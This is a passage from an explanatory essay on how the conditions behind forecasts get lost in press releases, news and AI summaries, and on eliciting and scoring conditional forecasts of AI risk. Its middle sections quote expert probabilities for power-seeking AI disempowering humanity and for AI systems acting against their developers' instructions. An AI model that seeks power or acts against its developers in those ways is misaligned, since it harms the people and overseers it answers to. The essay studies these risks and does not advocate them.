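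In the 2013 survey, about 35% of respondents with five years' experience or less said that climate scientists tend to make predictions from scenario-based model runs, compared with 15% of those with more than 15 years' experience.

This survey is more relevant to conditions than most of the other studies, because the IPCC uses "projection" to signal that a result rests on assumptions. But the questions were about definitions, and a scientist who says "prediction" may still state the condition. In a comment on Bray's post, the climate scientist Roger Pielke Sr. argued that projections are "what if" predictions and that calling them that would cause less confusion. Respondents in 2008 also read, before the questions, that people had misunderstood the two terms, which may have made them more careful than they are at work. A condition can also be lost when the right noun is used, since the researchers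 who developed RCP8.5 called it a scenario throughout but also called it "business as usual".

### From the paper to the news

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) traced claims from journal papers through press releases to the news. They collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. For each claim, they rated how strongly the paper, the press release and the news stories stated it. For example, they ranked a claim that wine "is associated with" cancer below one that it "might increase" the risk, and ranked both below one that it "increases" the risk. They counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if it made a stronger claim than the paper.

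| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories if the press release exaggerated | Share of news stories if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice than in the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Stronger conclusion about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, but they seem to have taken far more from the universities. The study can't prove that they copied it, because an exciting result might lead a press officer and a journalist to exaggerate independently. Copying is more likely, though, because journalists often work directly from press releases.

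Most of these exaggerations concern the strength of the evidence, not conditions. The coders called phrases like "might increase" *conditional* causal claims, but "might" only makes a claim less certain, without naming anything it depends on. The research on animals is a better parallel. "In mice" restricts a finding to the case the researchers tested, much as "if nobody acts" restricts a projection to the world the modellers assumed. A writer who drops either phrase applies the result to a case for which the researchers gave no figure. So when a press office leaves out a condition, most news stories will probably leave it out too.

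Journalists sometimes repeat a qualification from a press release, but they often leave it out. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), the Cardiff team studied a further 534 press releases, from leading journals. Only 14% of the relevant press releases had a caveat about causal claims, such as a warning that the study can't show cause and effect. When the press release had one, 46% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 10% when it didn't.

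The same team then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). Nine British press offices sent them 312 press releases shortly before publication. The researchers chose some at random and suggested adding a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect. They also chose some at random and suggested matching the wording of the headline and main claims to the evidence. The rest got only a trivial change of wording. Two coders who didn't know which press releases had received which suggestions then examined 2,257 news stories.

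Such a sentence appeared in 15% of the stories based on press releases in the caveat groups and 10% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was a weak test, however, because press offices turned down 45 of the 111 caveats that the researchers suggested and often included caveats in press releases where the researchers had suggested none. Adams and colleagues therefore also compared press releases by whether the final version contained a caveat. When it did, four out of five stories still omitted the caveat, and when it didn't, no story included one. This second comparison isn't randomised, since press offices chose which caveats to accept.

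The changes to headlines worked slightly better. In the randomised comparison, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence when the researchers had tried to adjust the press release, compared with 52% when they hadn't, a small but statistically significant difference. This is only modestly encouraging for conditions, because headline writers in the trial mostly had to keep a word like "may" or "linked", while a condition such as "if developers build as fast as they can" takes up most of a headline.

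These studies found little evidence that careful wording reduces news coverage, as press officers may fear. In the combined British data, journalists covered 63% of press releases with a caveat about causal claims and 47% of those without. For caveats about health advice, the shares were 48% and 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial found no sign of lost coverage either. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) cites one other study, which did find slightly less coverage for press releases with caveats. Like the earlier British studies, it was correlational.

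Journalists don't always make science sound more certain. Poynter, an American journalism institute, reported that a computer analysis of hundreds of thousands of papers and news articles suggested that journalists often understate findings, for instance by replacing exact numbers with words like "roughly". Fiscutean and Rosu used a dictionary of words that signal uncertainty to count how often they appeared in coverage of Covid-19. Early in the pandemic, both general and science-focused publications used these words more than before. By the time the pandemic was declared over, the general publications had returned to their old level, but the science-focused ones had not.

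These results are evidence against the idea that journalists strip out every qualification. But they don't show that conditions survive, because a sentence can become more cautious and still lose its "if". For example, "Perhaps roughly half a million people will die" is vaguer than the projection in Report 9, but it is an unconditional prediction.

### Summaries by language models

Many people now read AI summaries instead of the articles themselves. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarised. They checked whether the summaries changed statements about the people in a study into statements about people in general, the past tense into the present, or descriptions of results into recommendations. For example, a summary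 might change "the treatment reduced pain in these patients" to "the treatment reduces pain".

The worst performers, which included ChatGPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, made such changes in 26–73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in a model's summary as in a human writer's summary of the same kind of research. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies seemed to make the problem worse.

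Like dropping "in mice", these changes apply a result beyond the case it came from, so they are closer to lost conditions than the caveats in the British studies are. They still differ from lost conditions, because the texts were mostly reports of medical and scientific findings, and the word "if" is easier to notice than the past tense. A model might turn "reduced" into "reduces" and still keep "if nobody acts". Newer models have replaced all ten that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, so the percentages from that study shouldn't be used for the models of late 2026. Later models won't necessarily do better, since the newer models in the sample tended to generalise more than the older ones.

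### What supposing does to belief

Even when readers see the condition, thinking about it can make it seem more likely. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after being asked to imagine it or explain how it might come about. In one of the early studies, John Carroll (1978) asked people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning.

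Koehler argues that any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. In his account, people temporarily assume the hypothesis is true and check how well it fits what they know. While doing so, they see the problem in its terms, interpret the evidence in its favour and look less hard for alternatives. Later psychologists have described the basic effect as reliable. Tešić and Hahn, for example, write that explaining an event consistently increases confidence in it.

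Reading a conditional forecast is a task of this kind. To understand the engineer's 40%, a reader has to suppose that nobody repairs the spillway. If Koehler is right, supposing this should make the reader think it more likely that nobody will. This is the most direct link between the psychological research and dropped conditions, but reading an "if" takes much less effort than writing an explanation, so the effect may be smaller.

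The effect is also too small to account for a lost condition by itself. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% chance that the council does nothing and, after imagining it, moves to 70%, which would be a large change. With the engineer's other figure of 10% for a repaired dam, the reader's overall chance of failure should rise from 25% to

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.31

That is still nine points short of the headline's 40%. Other experiments on explanation suggest what might close the gap. When people predict something from an uncertain explanation, they tend to treat the explanation as either true or false instead of weighing both possibilities. A reader who does this would round the 70% up to certainty and arrive at 40%. Together, the two effects could turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, even for someone who could still repeat the condition correctly. This combination is a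 hypothesis, because the experiments tested the effects separately.

Edward Hirt and Keith Markman confirm that people judge an outcome more likely after merely being asked to imagine or explain it. But in their experiments, people who had to explain two plausible outcomes showed little of this bias. A forecaster might therefore reduce the bias by publishing the figure for a repaired dam beside the figure for a neglected one, which gives readers a second outcome to imagine.

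### Conditions inside a story

In a detailed scenario, the condition is often one of the events. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested how people judge such scenarios. At a 1982 forecasting conference, they split 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, into two groups. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The other estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* US-Soviet relations would be completely suspended.

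The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension. If both groups held the same beliefs, these estimates are inconsistent, because every future that includes both events also includes the suspension. Each group gave only one of the estimates, so no individual contradicted himself. The same is true of the AI Impacts surveys, where the narrower question about loss of control also got the higher median.

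Here C is the invasion and D is the suspension. An invasion would be a good reason to suspend relations, so P(D|C) is high. The analysts should have multiplied it by P(C), the small chance of an invasion. They may have been too impressed by how naturally D followed from C, and given too little weight to how unlikely C was. That would be only a partial loss of the condition, since anyone who had ignored how unlikely an invasion was would have given a figure far above 0.47%.

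Extending these findings to conditions is fairly well justified for scenarios like *AI 2027*, which narrate their conditions as events. The case is weaker for a single sentence with an "if", which tells no story and states its condition openly. The error also depends on how the question is worded. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. About 65% of them gave the second group the higher figure. When others were asked how many out of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made the mistake. Evidently, a change of wording is sometimes enough to make people notice that the combination must be rarer.

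### Uncertain forecasts read as definite ones

Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, describe what they call the "deterministic construal error", in which people mistake a picture of uncertainty for a picture of something definite. They discovered it by accident in an experiment on weather forecasts. Participants saw the expected daytime high and night-time low, each with a bracket for the range that had an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature. A prominent key explained every number. When asked for the most likely temperatures, 36% of participants gave the top of the bracket as the daytime high and the bottom as the night-time low. They had mistaken the range of uncertainty for the ordinary difference between day and night temperatures.

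The researchers tried broken lines, blurred edges, a bracket facing the other way and a key inside the forecast, but people made the mistake about as often as before. When the researchers replaced the picture with the same information in words and numbers, 94% of participants answered correctly. Training doesn't always prevent such errors. In another study that Joslyn and Savelli review, a third of professional weather forecasters thought a map's deeper colours meant more rain, when they meant a higher chance of rain.

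These experiments were about uncertainty, and none of the forecasts had a condition. The results probably apply to some graphs of climate scenarios, where a line rises steeply towards 2100 and the assumptions behind it appear only in a label. A reader who ignores the label sees a prediction, just as participants who ignored the key saw a daytime high. But the results have little bearing on headlines and summaries, because those are already in words, and putting the forecasts in words nearly eliminated the error.

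The same review also contains evidence that people are less naive than the error suggests. Participants who saw only a single temperature did not expect it to be exactly right, and they correctly expected forecasts further ahead to be less accurate. They also allowed for a wider range of temperatures than participants who saw the 80% range. Readers of an alarming forecast may likewise mentally add an "unless somebody does something" that the headline omits. If many do, a lost condition misleads fewer people than the wording implies. These experiments don't test that, because a reader can know that all forecasts are uncertain without knowing which conditions a particular forecast assumes.

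### Whether readers notice a caveat and keep it

In four experiments, Bott and colleagues tested how caveats affect readers. In part of the first, 164 people recruited online each read nine short science stories. Three had no caveat, three ended with a sentence saying more research was needed, and three also explained why. Half the participants rated how confident the researchers seemed, and half rated how interesting the story was. Across the experiments with ordinary readers, caveats made the researchers seem more cautious but did not make the stories less interesting or harder to understand. In the last experiment, journalism students in a mock newsroom chose which press releases to publish. Caveats didn't affect their choices, and the students rarely mentioned them when explaining why they rejected a release.

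It is less clear whether this would be true of conditions. A story is still worth publishing with the caveat "more research is needed", but an "if" can remove the reason to publish it. A forecast that half a million people will die is news to every reader in the country, but if they would die only if everybody ignored the epidemic, it is news mainly to people who think that everybody might. An editor could therefore be willing to print caveats and still prefer to leave out a condition.

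The participants also answered straight after reading, so the ratings show that they noticed the caveats but not that they would remember them. Bott and colleagues mention experiments on corrections, which give some reason to doubt that they would. In a typical one, people read that investigators blamed a fire on gas cylinders in a closet, and then that the closet was empty. When asked later what caused the fire, they still refer to the cylinders. Unlike a correction, a condition is part of the claim from the start, but it can work like a correction if a story begins with the bare figure and gives the condition further down, as *Futurism* did with Christiano's coin flip. Putting the "if" before the number would avoid this, though these experiments didn't compare the two orders.

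Researchers could test memory for conditions directly, and at little expense, by giving people the engineer's 40% forecast for an unrepaired dam and telling them that the council will probably do the repair. A week later they would ask how likely the dam is to fail, and then what the forecast assumed. Among people who answered 40%, those who couldn't name the assumption would have forgotten the condition, while the rest would have remembered it but failed to use it. Repeating the "if" might help the first group, but the second would need to be told the chance of failure if the council does the repair.

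## How to ask experts for conditional forecasts

Most published estimates of the danger from AI answer a single question, giving either a conditional or an unconditional forecast but not both. Readers can learn the other figure only if someone asks an expert for it. A few research projects have asked experts for conditional forecasts, and how they asked determines what readers can work out from the answers.

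### A chain of premises

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The forum post *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk* summarises his method. He split the disaster into steps, estimated the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. In 2023, 21 superforecasters (generalists with excellent records of predicting world events) answered the same questions.

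| Step, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that is capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 25% |
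| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

Someone who grants the first step can leave out the 0.65, which gives 0.079, or about 8%. AI has advanced quickly since 2021, so the 8% now better reflects what his other five judgements imply.

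The group medians in the superforecasters' column multiply to only 0.2%, a fifth of their answer for the whole chain. This gap could arise even if every forecaster multiplied correctly, because the median of many people's products can be far from the product of their medians. Anyone checking experts for consistency therefore has to do it person by person.

The chain is most useful for finding where forecasters disagree. Open Philanthropy asked a dozen reviewers for their own figures, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares. Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that the technology would arrive. His overall estimate was low almost entirely because he gave 0.1% to the step about safe versions and 0.5% to the step about disempowerment.

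Another philosopher, David Wallace, put the overall risk at 2%, lower than Carlsmith's estimate, but he gave the technology only a 10% chance of arriving by 2070. His figures imply a risk of about 17% if it does arrive by then, about twice Carlsmith's 8%. A list of overall estimates would therefore rank the two men in the wrong order for anyone asking how dangerous they think the technology is.

Several reviewers objected that long chains push estimates down, a complaint known as the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to write 98% for any step, and they may forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. These small errors compound. If each of Carlsmith's first five figures were too low by a tenth, so that 65% should have been 71.5%, the result should have been 8.3% instead of 5.1%. A chain also leaves out any route to disaster that skips a step. Daniel Kokotajlo's six figures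 multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%.

Soares and Eli Lifland would reverse the chain of conditions and ask what has to go right. If survival requires four successes, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of survival is 41% and the risk is 59%. This multiplication is as valid as Carlsmith's, so the result depends partly on whether the forecaster breaks survival or catastrophe into steps.

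Carlsmith replied that a forecaster who refuses to break up a claim can overlook how many things it requires. This is a real danger, and the analysts who overrated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland combined with a break in relations might have done better by estimating each step in turn. Carlsmith also added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer steps and in both directions, and he thought that routes outside his premises would add only a percentage point or two. His own range for the risk was 0.1% to 40%, so the objection is about where the best guess should lie within a very wide range.

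A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He doesn't seem to have published new figures for the six steps, so nobody else can tell whether he had come to expect the technology sooner or to think it more dangerous.

### Finding conditions worth asking about

Carlsmith chose his own conditions, but the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve forecasts, asked experts to suggest some. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the researchers defined as a fall in world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. They then named events that would change that probability a lot and were at least 10% likely, in some cases given an earlier event in the tree.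 The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with definite answers.

To find out which questions mattered, they asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how high they would put the extinction risk if it happened or didn't. From these answers they computed each question's *value of information*, which depends on how much the forecaster expects their estimate of the risk to change after learning the answer.

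The arithmetic is easiest to see with the average size of the move. If C happens, the forecaster moves from P(D) to P(D|C), a distance of P(not C) times the gap between the two conditional forecasts. If C doesn't happen, she moves the other way by P(C) times the gap. Weighting each move by its probability gives

average move = 2 × P(C) × P(not C) × gap

Suppose her overall estimate of the extinction risk is 10%, and she considers two possible questions.

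| Event | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Average move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking but very unlikely | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 1.0 points |
| Less dramatic | 40% | 16% | 6% | 4.8 points |

The less dramatic question is worth nearly five times as much. The shocking event would change her mind far more if it happened, but it almost certainly won't, and learning that it didn't would tell her very little.

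McCaslin and colleagues give each question a standardised score for how informative it is, as a percentage of the maximum possible value. The best question from the interviews, on whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, scored 6.3%. The best of ten popular questions from public forecasting sites scored 0.3%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative.

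The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because users of those sites pick questions they find interesting in themselves. The factor of nine is also rough, since it comes from only eight forecasters. The scores rely on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which nobody can check until the events either happen or don't. Even the answer to the highest-scoring question would leave these forecasters with most of their uncertainty.

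The method is laborious, and the researchers recommend shorter interviews with one or two questions each. The careful wording of the questions may be the most reusable part of the work. For instance, one question asks whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do any of several things, such as freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for over a year. If an expert had predicted only that "AI starts to disempower people", it would have been hard to settle whether that had happened.

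### Slow and rapid progress

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every few weeks. For many of the questions, respondents forecast an outcome given the level of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, and a moderate scenario lies between the two.

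In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The last row of the table comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). All figures are the experts' medians.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
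|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | – |

Because the panel answered with and without a scenario, a reader can check the answers against each other. If progress had to be either slow or rapid, the 2030 figures would fit together only if experts gave rapid progress a 24% chance:

0.24 × 1% + 0.76 × 0.08% = 0.3%

The 2050 figures would require a 25% chance of rapid progress if the moderate scenario were left out. That scenario has some probability and presumably carries a risk between the other two, so the chance of rapid progress must be lower than 25%. Group medians don't have to obey the formula exactly, but these come close enough to suggest that the experts took the scenarios seriously. The check also shows that a headline giving a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, without mentioning rapid progress, would overstate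 the experts' forecast.

A similar check resolves an apparent contradiction in a survey of economists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave moderate progress by 2030 a 47% chance and rapid progress 14%, yet they expected growth only a little above the usual projections. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives their median forecasts for annual American growth by 2050 as 2% with slow progress, 2.8% with moderate and 3.5% with rapid. Weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, with the remaining 39% for slow progress, these average 2.6%, close to the survey's median unconditional forecast of 2.5%. The economists expected AI to improve a good deal but thought that even large improvements would take a long time to raise growth.

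LEAP also shows why the wording of a question needs care. Its first report stated that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, but the question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of the previous five years. An expert might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% to choose it mistakenly if it didn't. Her best answer would then be 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%, which is close to her 20%. If she expected a quarter of the panel to make the mistake, her answer would be 36%. A comment under the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, records that the institute corrected the report after readers complained. The question was worded this way so that a vote by the panel could resolve it. But panellists who misread it may have given their own probability of rapid progress, and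 correcting the report can't show which question they answered.

Even forecasting specialists can change a forecast when they repeat it. The institute's September 2026 post attributes a 25% chance of "human extinction within the next few decades" to Dario Amodei. He gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and he didn't specify a time period.

### The Delphi study

LEAP's scenarios describe how capable AI becomes, which no single government or company decides. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead asked for forecasts conditional on what people do about the risks. They surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts judged 24 kinds of risk for the five years to late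 2030, with each expert rating only risks in their own field.

In the business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments "continue their existing practices" and add no further measures against AI risks. In the pragmatic mitigations scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Explicitly defining business as usual as no additional policy avoids an ambiguity that caused confusion in climate science, where the term could also be read as the most likely future.

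Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. The table gives the average probabilities for some of the most serious risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21% | 12% |
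| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) were the other two that stayed above 10%.

These numbers are much higher than LEAP's 0.3% for 2030, probably mostly because the two studies define catastrophe differently. Saeri and colleagues defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible such as democracy. LEAP's definition requires about 800 million deaths. The financial threshold is by far the easiest to reach. LEAP also used $100 billion, but as the alternative to 50 deaths in its definition of a "major AI-driven harm event", which its median expert thought 62% likely by 2050. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have concentrated on different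 ones. We therefore can't tell from the averages how much of the 21.5% is for mass death.

A reader also can't combine the 18 risks into one probability. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9^18, or about 15%, so at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely. But a single disaster could count under several headings. For example, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. With enough overlap, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the largest single risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts for the joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer one.

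The condition about mitigation is deliberately vague. The researchers feared that a specific figure, such as a percentage of national income, would influence people without meaning much to them. They concede that experts may have imagined different policies, such as a voluntary code or a licensing system, so the fall from 21.5% to 12% isn't the expected benefit of any particular measure. The published results also don't include a probability for either scenario. Even if they did, P(D) could lie outside the two figures, because governments might do much more than is cost-effective or dismantle existing protections.

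Reports of the study omit, delay or change its condition. The researchers' own forum post, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, states the business-as-usual assumption in its summary but omits it from the line saying that 18 of 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) begins with unconditional one-in-five odds that AI will acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm "that could kill millions". It gives the financial threshold and the condition, "if companies and organizations stay on the current course", only later. Another news text, *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*, states a harsher condition than the study's, since a world that continues its existing practices is already taking some action.

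### Risk given a pause and the effect of a pause

Someone deciding whether to support mitigation can treat the difference between 21.5% and 12% as its benefit only if the two groups of futures differ in no other way. A conditional probability describes the futures in which C happens, and those may have other things in common.

Governments are more likely to agree to pause AI development if AI looks dangerous. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI turns out to be hard to control, with frightening incidents along the way, and a 70% chance that it turns out to be fairly easy to control. All the figures here are invented.

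| | Hard to control (30%) | Easy to control (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause | 60% | 5% |
| Risk of disaster with a pause | 30% | 2% |
| Risk of disaster without one | 50% | 4% |

Pausing lowers the risk in both columns. But of the futures with a pause, which have a total probability of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215, most are ones in which AI is hard to control. The risk given a pause is therefore

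(0.18 × 0.30 + 0.035 × 0.02) ÷ 0.215 = 25%

and the risk given no pause is

(0.12 × 0.50 + 0.665 × 0.04) ÷ 0.785 = 11%

A newspaper could accurately report that this forecaster sees more than twice as much danger in a world that pauses, and its readers would conclude that pausing is a mistake.

To estimate the effect of imposing a pause, the forecaster has to keep the chance that AI is hard to control at 30% with or without a pause. The risk is then 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 2%, or 10.4%, if somebody imposes a pause, and 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 4%, or 17.8%, if somebody prevents one. By this calculation, a pause lowers the risk by about seven percentage points. Philosophers and statisticians call these two figures causal. They call the earlier pair evidential, because those figures treat a pause as evidence about whether AI is hard to control.

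Both pairs are valid, but they have different uses. The evidential figures are the right ones for the law of total probability, and 0.215 × 25% + 0.785 × 11% correctly gives this forecaster's overall risk of 14%. Averaging the causal figures in the same way gives 16%. A government deciding whether to pause needs the causal figures.

The same problem affects the studies above. Large-scale deaths from AI, the event that scored highest in the conditional trees, would be a terrible sign for the future, but much of its value as a question comes from what it would reveal about AI and governments. The Forecasting Research Institute writes that its scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress. The identification is only partial because rapid progress by 2030 is more likely if governments don't restrict AI, and weak government might raise the risk by itself. Some of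 the fivefold gap between the slow and rapid worlds could therefore be due to weak government. The gap could also understate the effect of rapid progress, if such progress is more likely when the technology proves easy to control.

It matters what a conditional forecast is compared with. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports in a heading that rapid progress would increase American life expectancy by almost 16 years by 2100. That is the rise from today's 79 to the median forecast of 95 with rapid progress. But the experts expected 85 with slow progress, so the difference between rapid and slow progress is ten years, as the text under the heading explains.

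An interviewer who wants the causal figure can ask for it directly. The institute came close to doing this when it surveyed economists about the effects of policies within a scenario. They predicted that job retraining would raise labour force participation by one percentage point if AI progress is rapid. Because the scenario is the same with and without the retraining, the economists are less likely to confuse the policy's effect with that of the circumstances that would prompt it.

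### A worked set of questions

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a ban on training larger AI models would change the risk of a disaster. The condition "if there is a pause" is too vague, because one expert may imagine a treaty with inspectors and another a promise by three companies. A checkable condition could read as follows:

*C: On 31 December 2028, laws in force in both the United States and China forbid anyone to train an AI model using more than 10^26 calculations.*

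The outcome needs the same treatment.

*D: Between 1 January 2029 and 31 December 2033, AI systems acting against their developers' instructions cause at least one million deaths within a single year.*

Before the first expert answers, the researcher would name the people who will settle any dispute about either event. The researcher would also set the dates so that the condition, C, is settled before the period for the outcome, D, begins. Otherwise, a ban that governments pass in response to a disaster would count as the condition followed by the outcome, and bans would appear to raise the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar order in its survey on AI and biological risk. It asked experts for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 if AI models achieved certain evaluation results in the first quarter of 2026. The median expert's forecast rose from 0.3% a year to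 1.5% given certain capabilities, and by April 2026 anybody could look up whether the models had achieved them.

The researcher then asks for each of these probabilities. The answers are one invented expert's.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is D? | 5% |
| How likely is C? | 20% |
| If C happens, how likely is D? | 6% |
| If C doesn't happen, how likely is D? | 3% |
| If a lottery brought C about, how likely would D be? | 2% |
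| If a lottery prevented C, how likely would D be? | 4% |

The expert gives the overall figure first so that it is a judgement, not a calculation from the other figures. The lottery questions isolate the causal effect because a lottery's result doesn't depend on how dangerous AI looks, and so isn't evidence of the danger.

This expert's 5% lies between the two conditional forecasts, as it must, but it doesn't equal their weighted average:

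0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 3% = 3.6%

The researcher shouldn't just replace 5% with 3.6%, because any of the four numbers could be wrong. The expert may think a ban is much more likely than 20%, or may have been imagining a worse world without a ban when answering the first question. The researcher should point out the discrepancy and ask the expert which answer to change. Suppose the expert decides that 5% was too high and changes it to 3.6%.

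The lottery answers and the rest can both be true, as with the pause. This expert expects governments to pass a ban mainly if AI looks dangerous, and so thinks D more likely if a ban happens (6% against 3%). The expert also thinks a ban would help, so the expert's lottery answers put D lower if somebody imposes one (2% against 4%).

### Scoring when the condition fails

This expert thinks there will most likely be no ban at the end of 2028. If there isn't, the forecast of 6% gets no score, just as a bookmaker returns the stakes when a race is cancelled. Whether a disaster happened in the following five years wouldn't count for or against the forecast. Under this rule, the CDC's Ebola projection, which has a reputation as a failed prediction, would have counted as neither a failure nor a success.

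The other forecasts still get scores. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. If there is no ban and no disaster, the scores are:

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| C | 20% | 0.04 |
| D if C happens | 6% | None |
| D if C doesn't happen | 3% | 0.0009 |
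| D overall, as revised | 3.6% | 0.0013 |

Cancelling the score doesn't give the expert a reason to lie. Suppose she believes that P(D|C) is *p* and reports *q*. Her expected penalty is

P(C) × [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²]

The part in square brackets is smallest when *q* equals *p*, and multiplying by P(C) doesn't change that. So she does best to report her true probability, provided she can't influence whether C happens. But the less likely C is, the less her answer affects her expected score. If the condition has a 2% chance, there is a 98% chance that nobody will ever score her answer, so she has little incentive to think hard about it. Scoring therefore does least to encourage honest forecasts when the condition is least likely, and those forecasts are also the most misleading to quote without their conditions.

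Researchers can partly get round this by asking about many conditions. If 50 conditions each have a 20% chance, about ten should come true, which is enough to give some idea of whether an expert's conditional forecasts are any good. It also helps to ask about outcomes more common than a million deaths, because a handful of forecasts about very rare events can't distinguish an expert who gives 3% from one who gives 0.3%. AI models can answer far more questions than a human panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) publishes weekly risk forecasts from several models and also asks them how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

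When the outcome won't be known in time to score forecasts against it, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. It works immediately and for any condition, however unlikely. But a forecaster who is right when everyone else is wrong scores badly. LEAP's 23% also shows how easily people can mistake a prediction about a panel for a prediction about the world.

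No rule can score the two lottery answers, even if C comes true, because whether there is a ban will depend partly on how dangerous AI looks, and nobody will see the same world with the other choice. The best available evidence is the kind researchers gathered by rerunning the Ebola and Covid-19 models with the measures people actually took. Others can't rerun an expert's judgement that way, so the researcher should at least ask for the reasons behind the 2% and the 4%, and write them down before anyone knows the outcome.

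## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities, and how to report them

An interviewer who asks one expert all six questions about the training ban gets six numbers, and somebody then has to choose which to publish. Climate researchers have argued since 2001 about whether to publish probabilities at all.

### The emission scenarios of 2000

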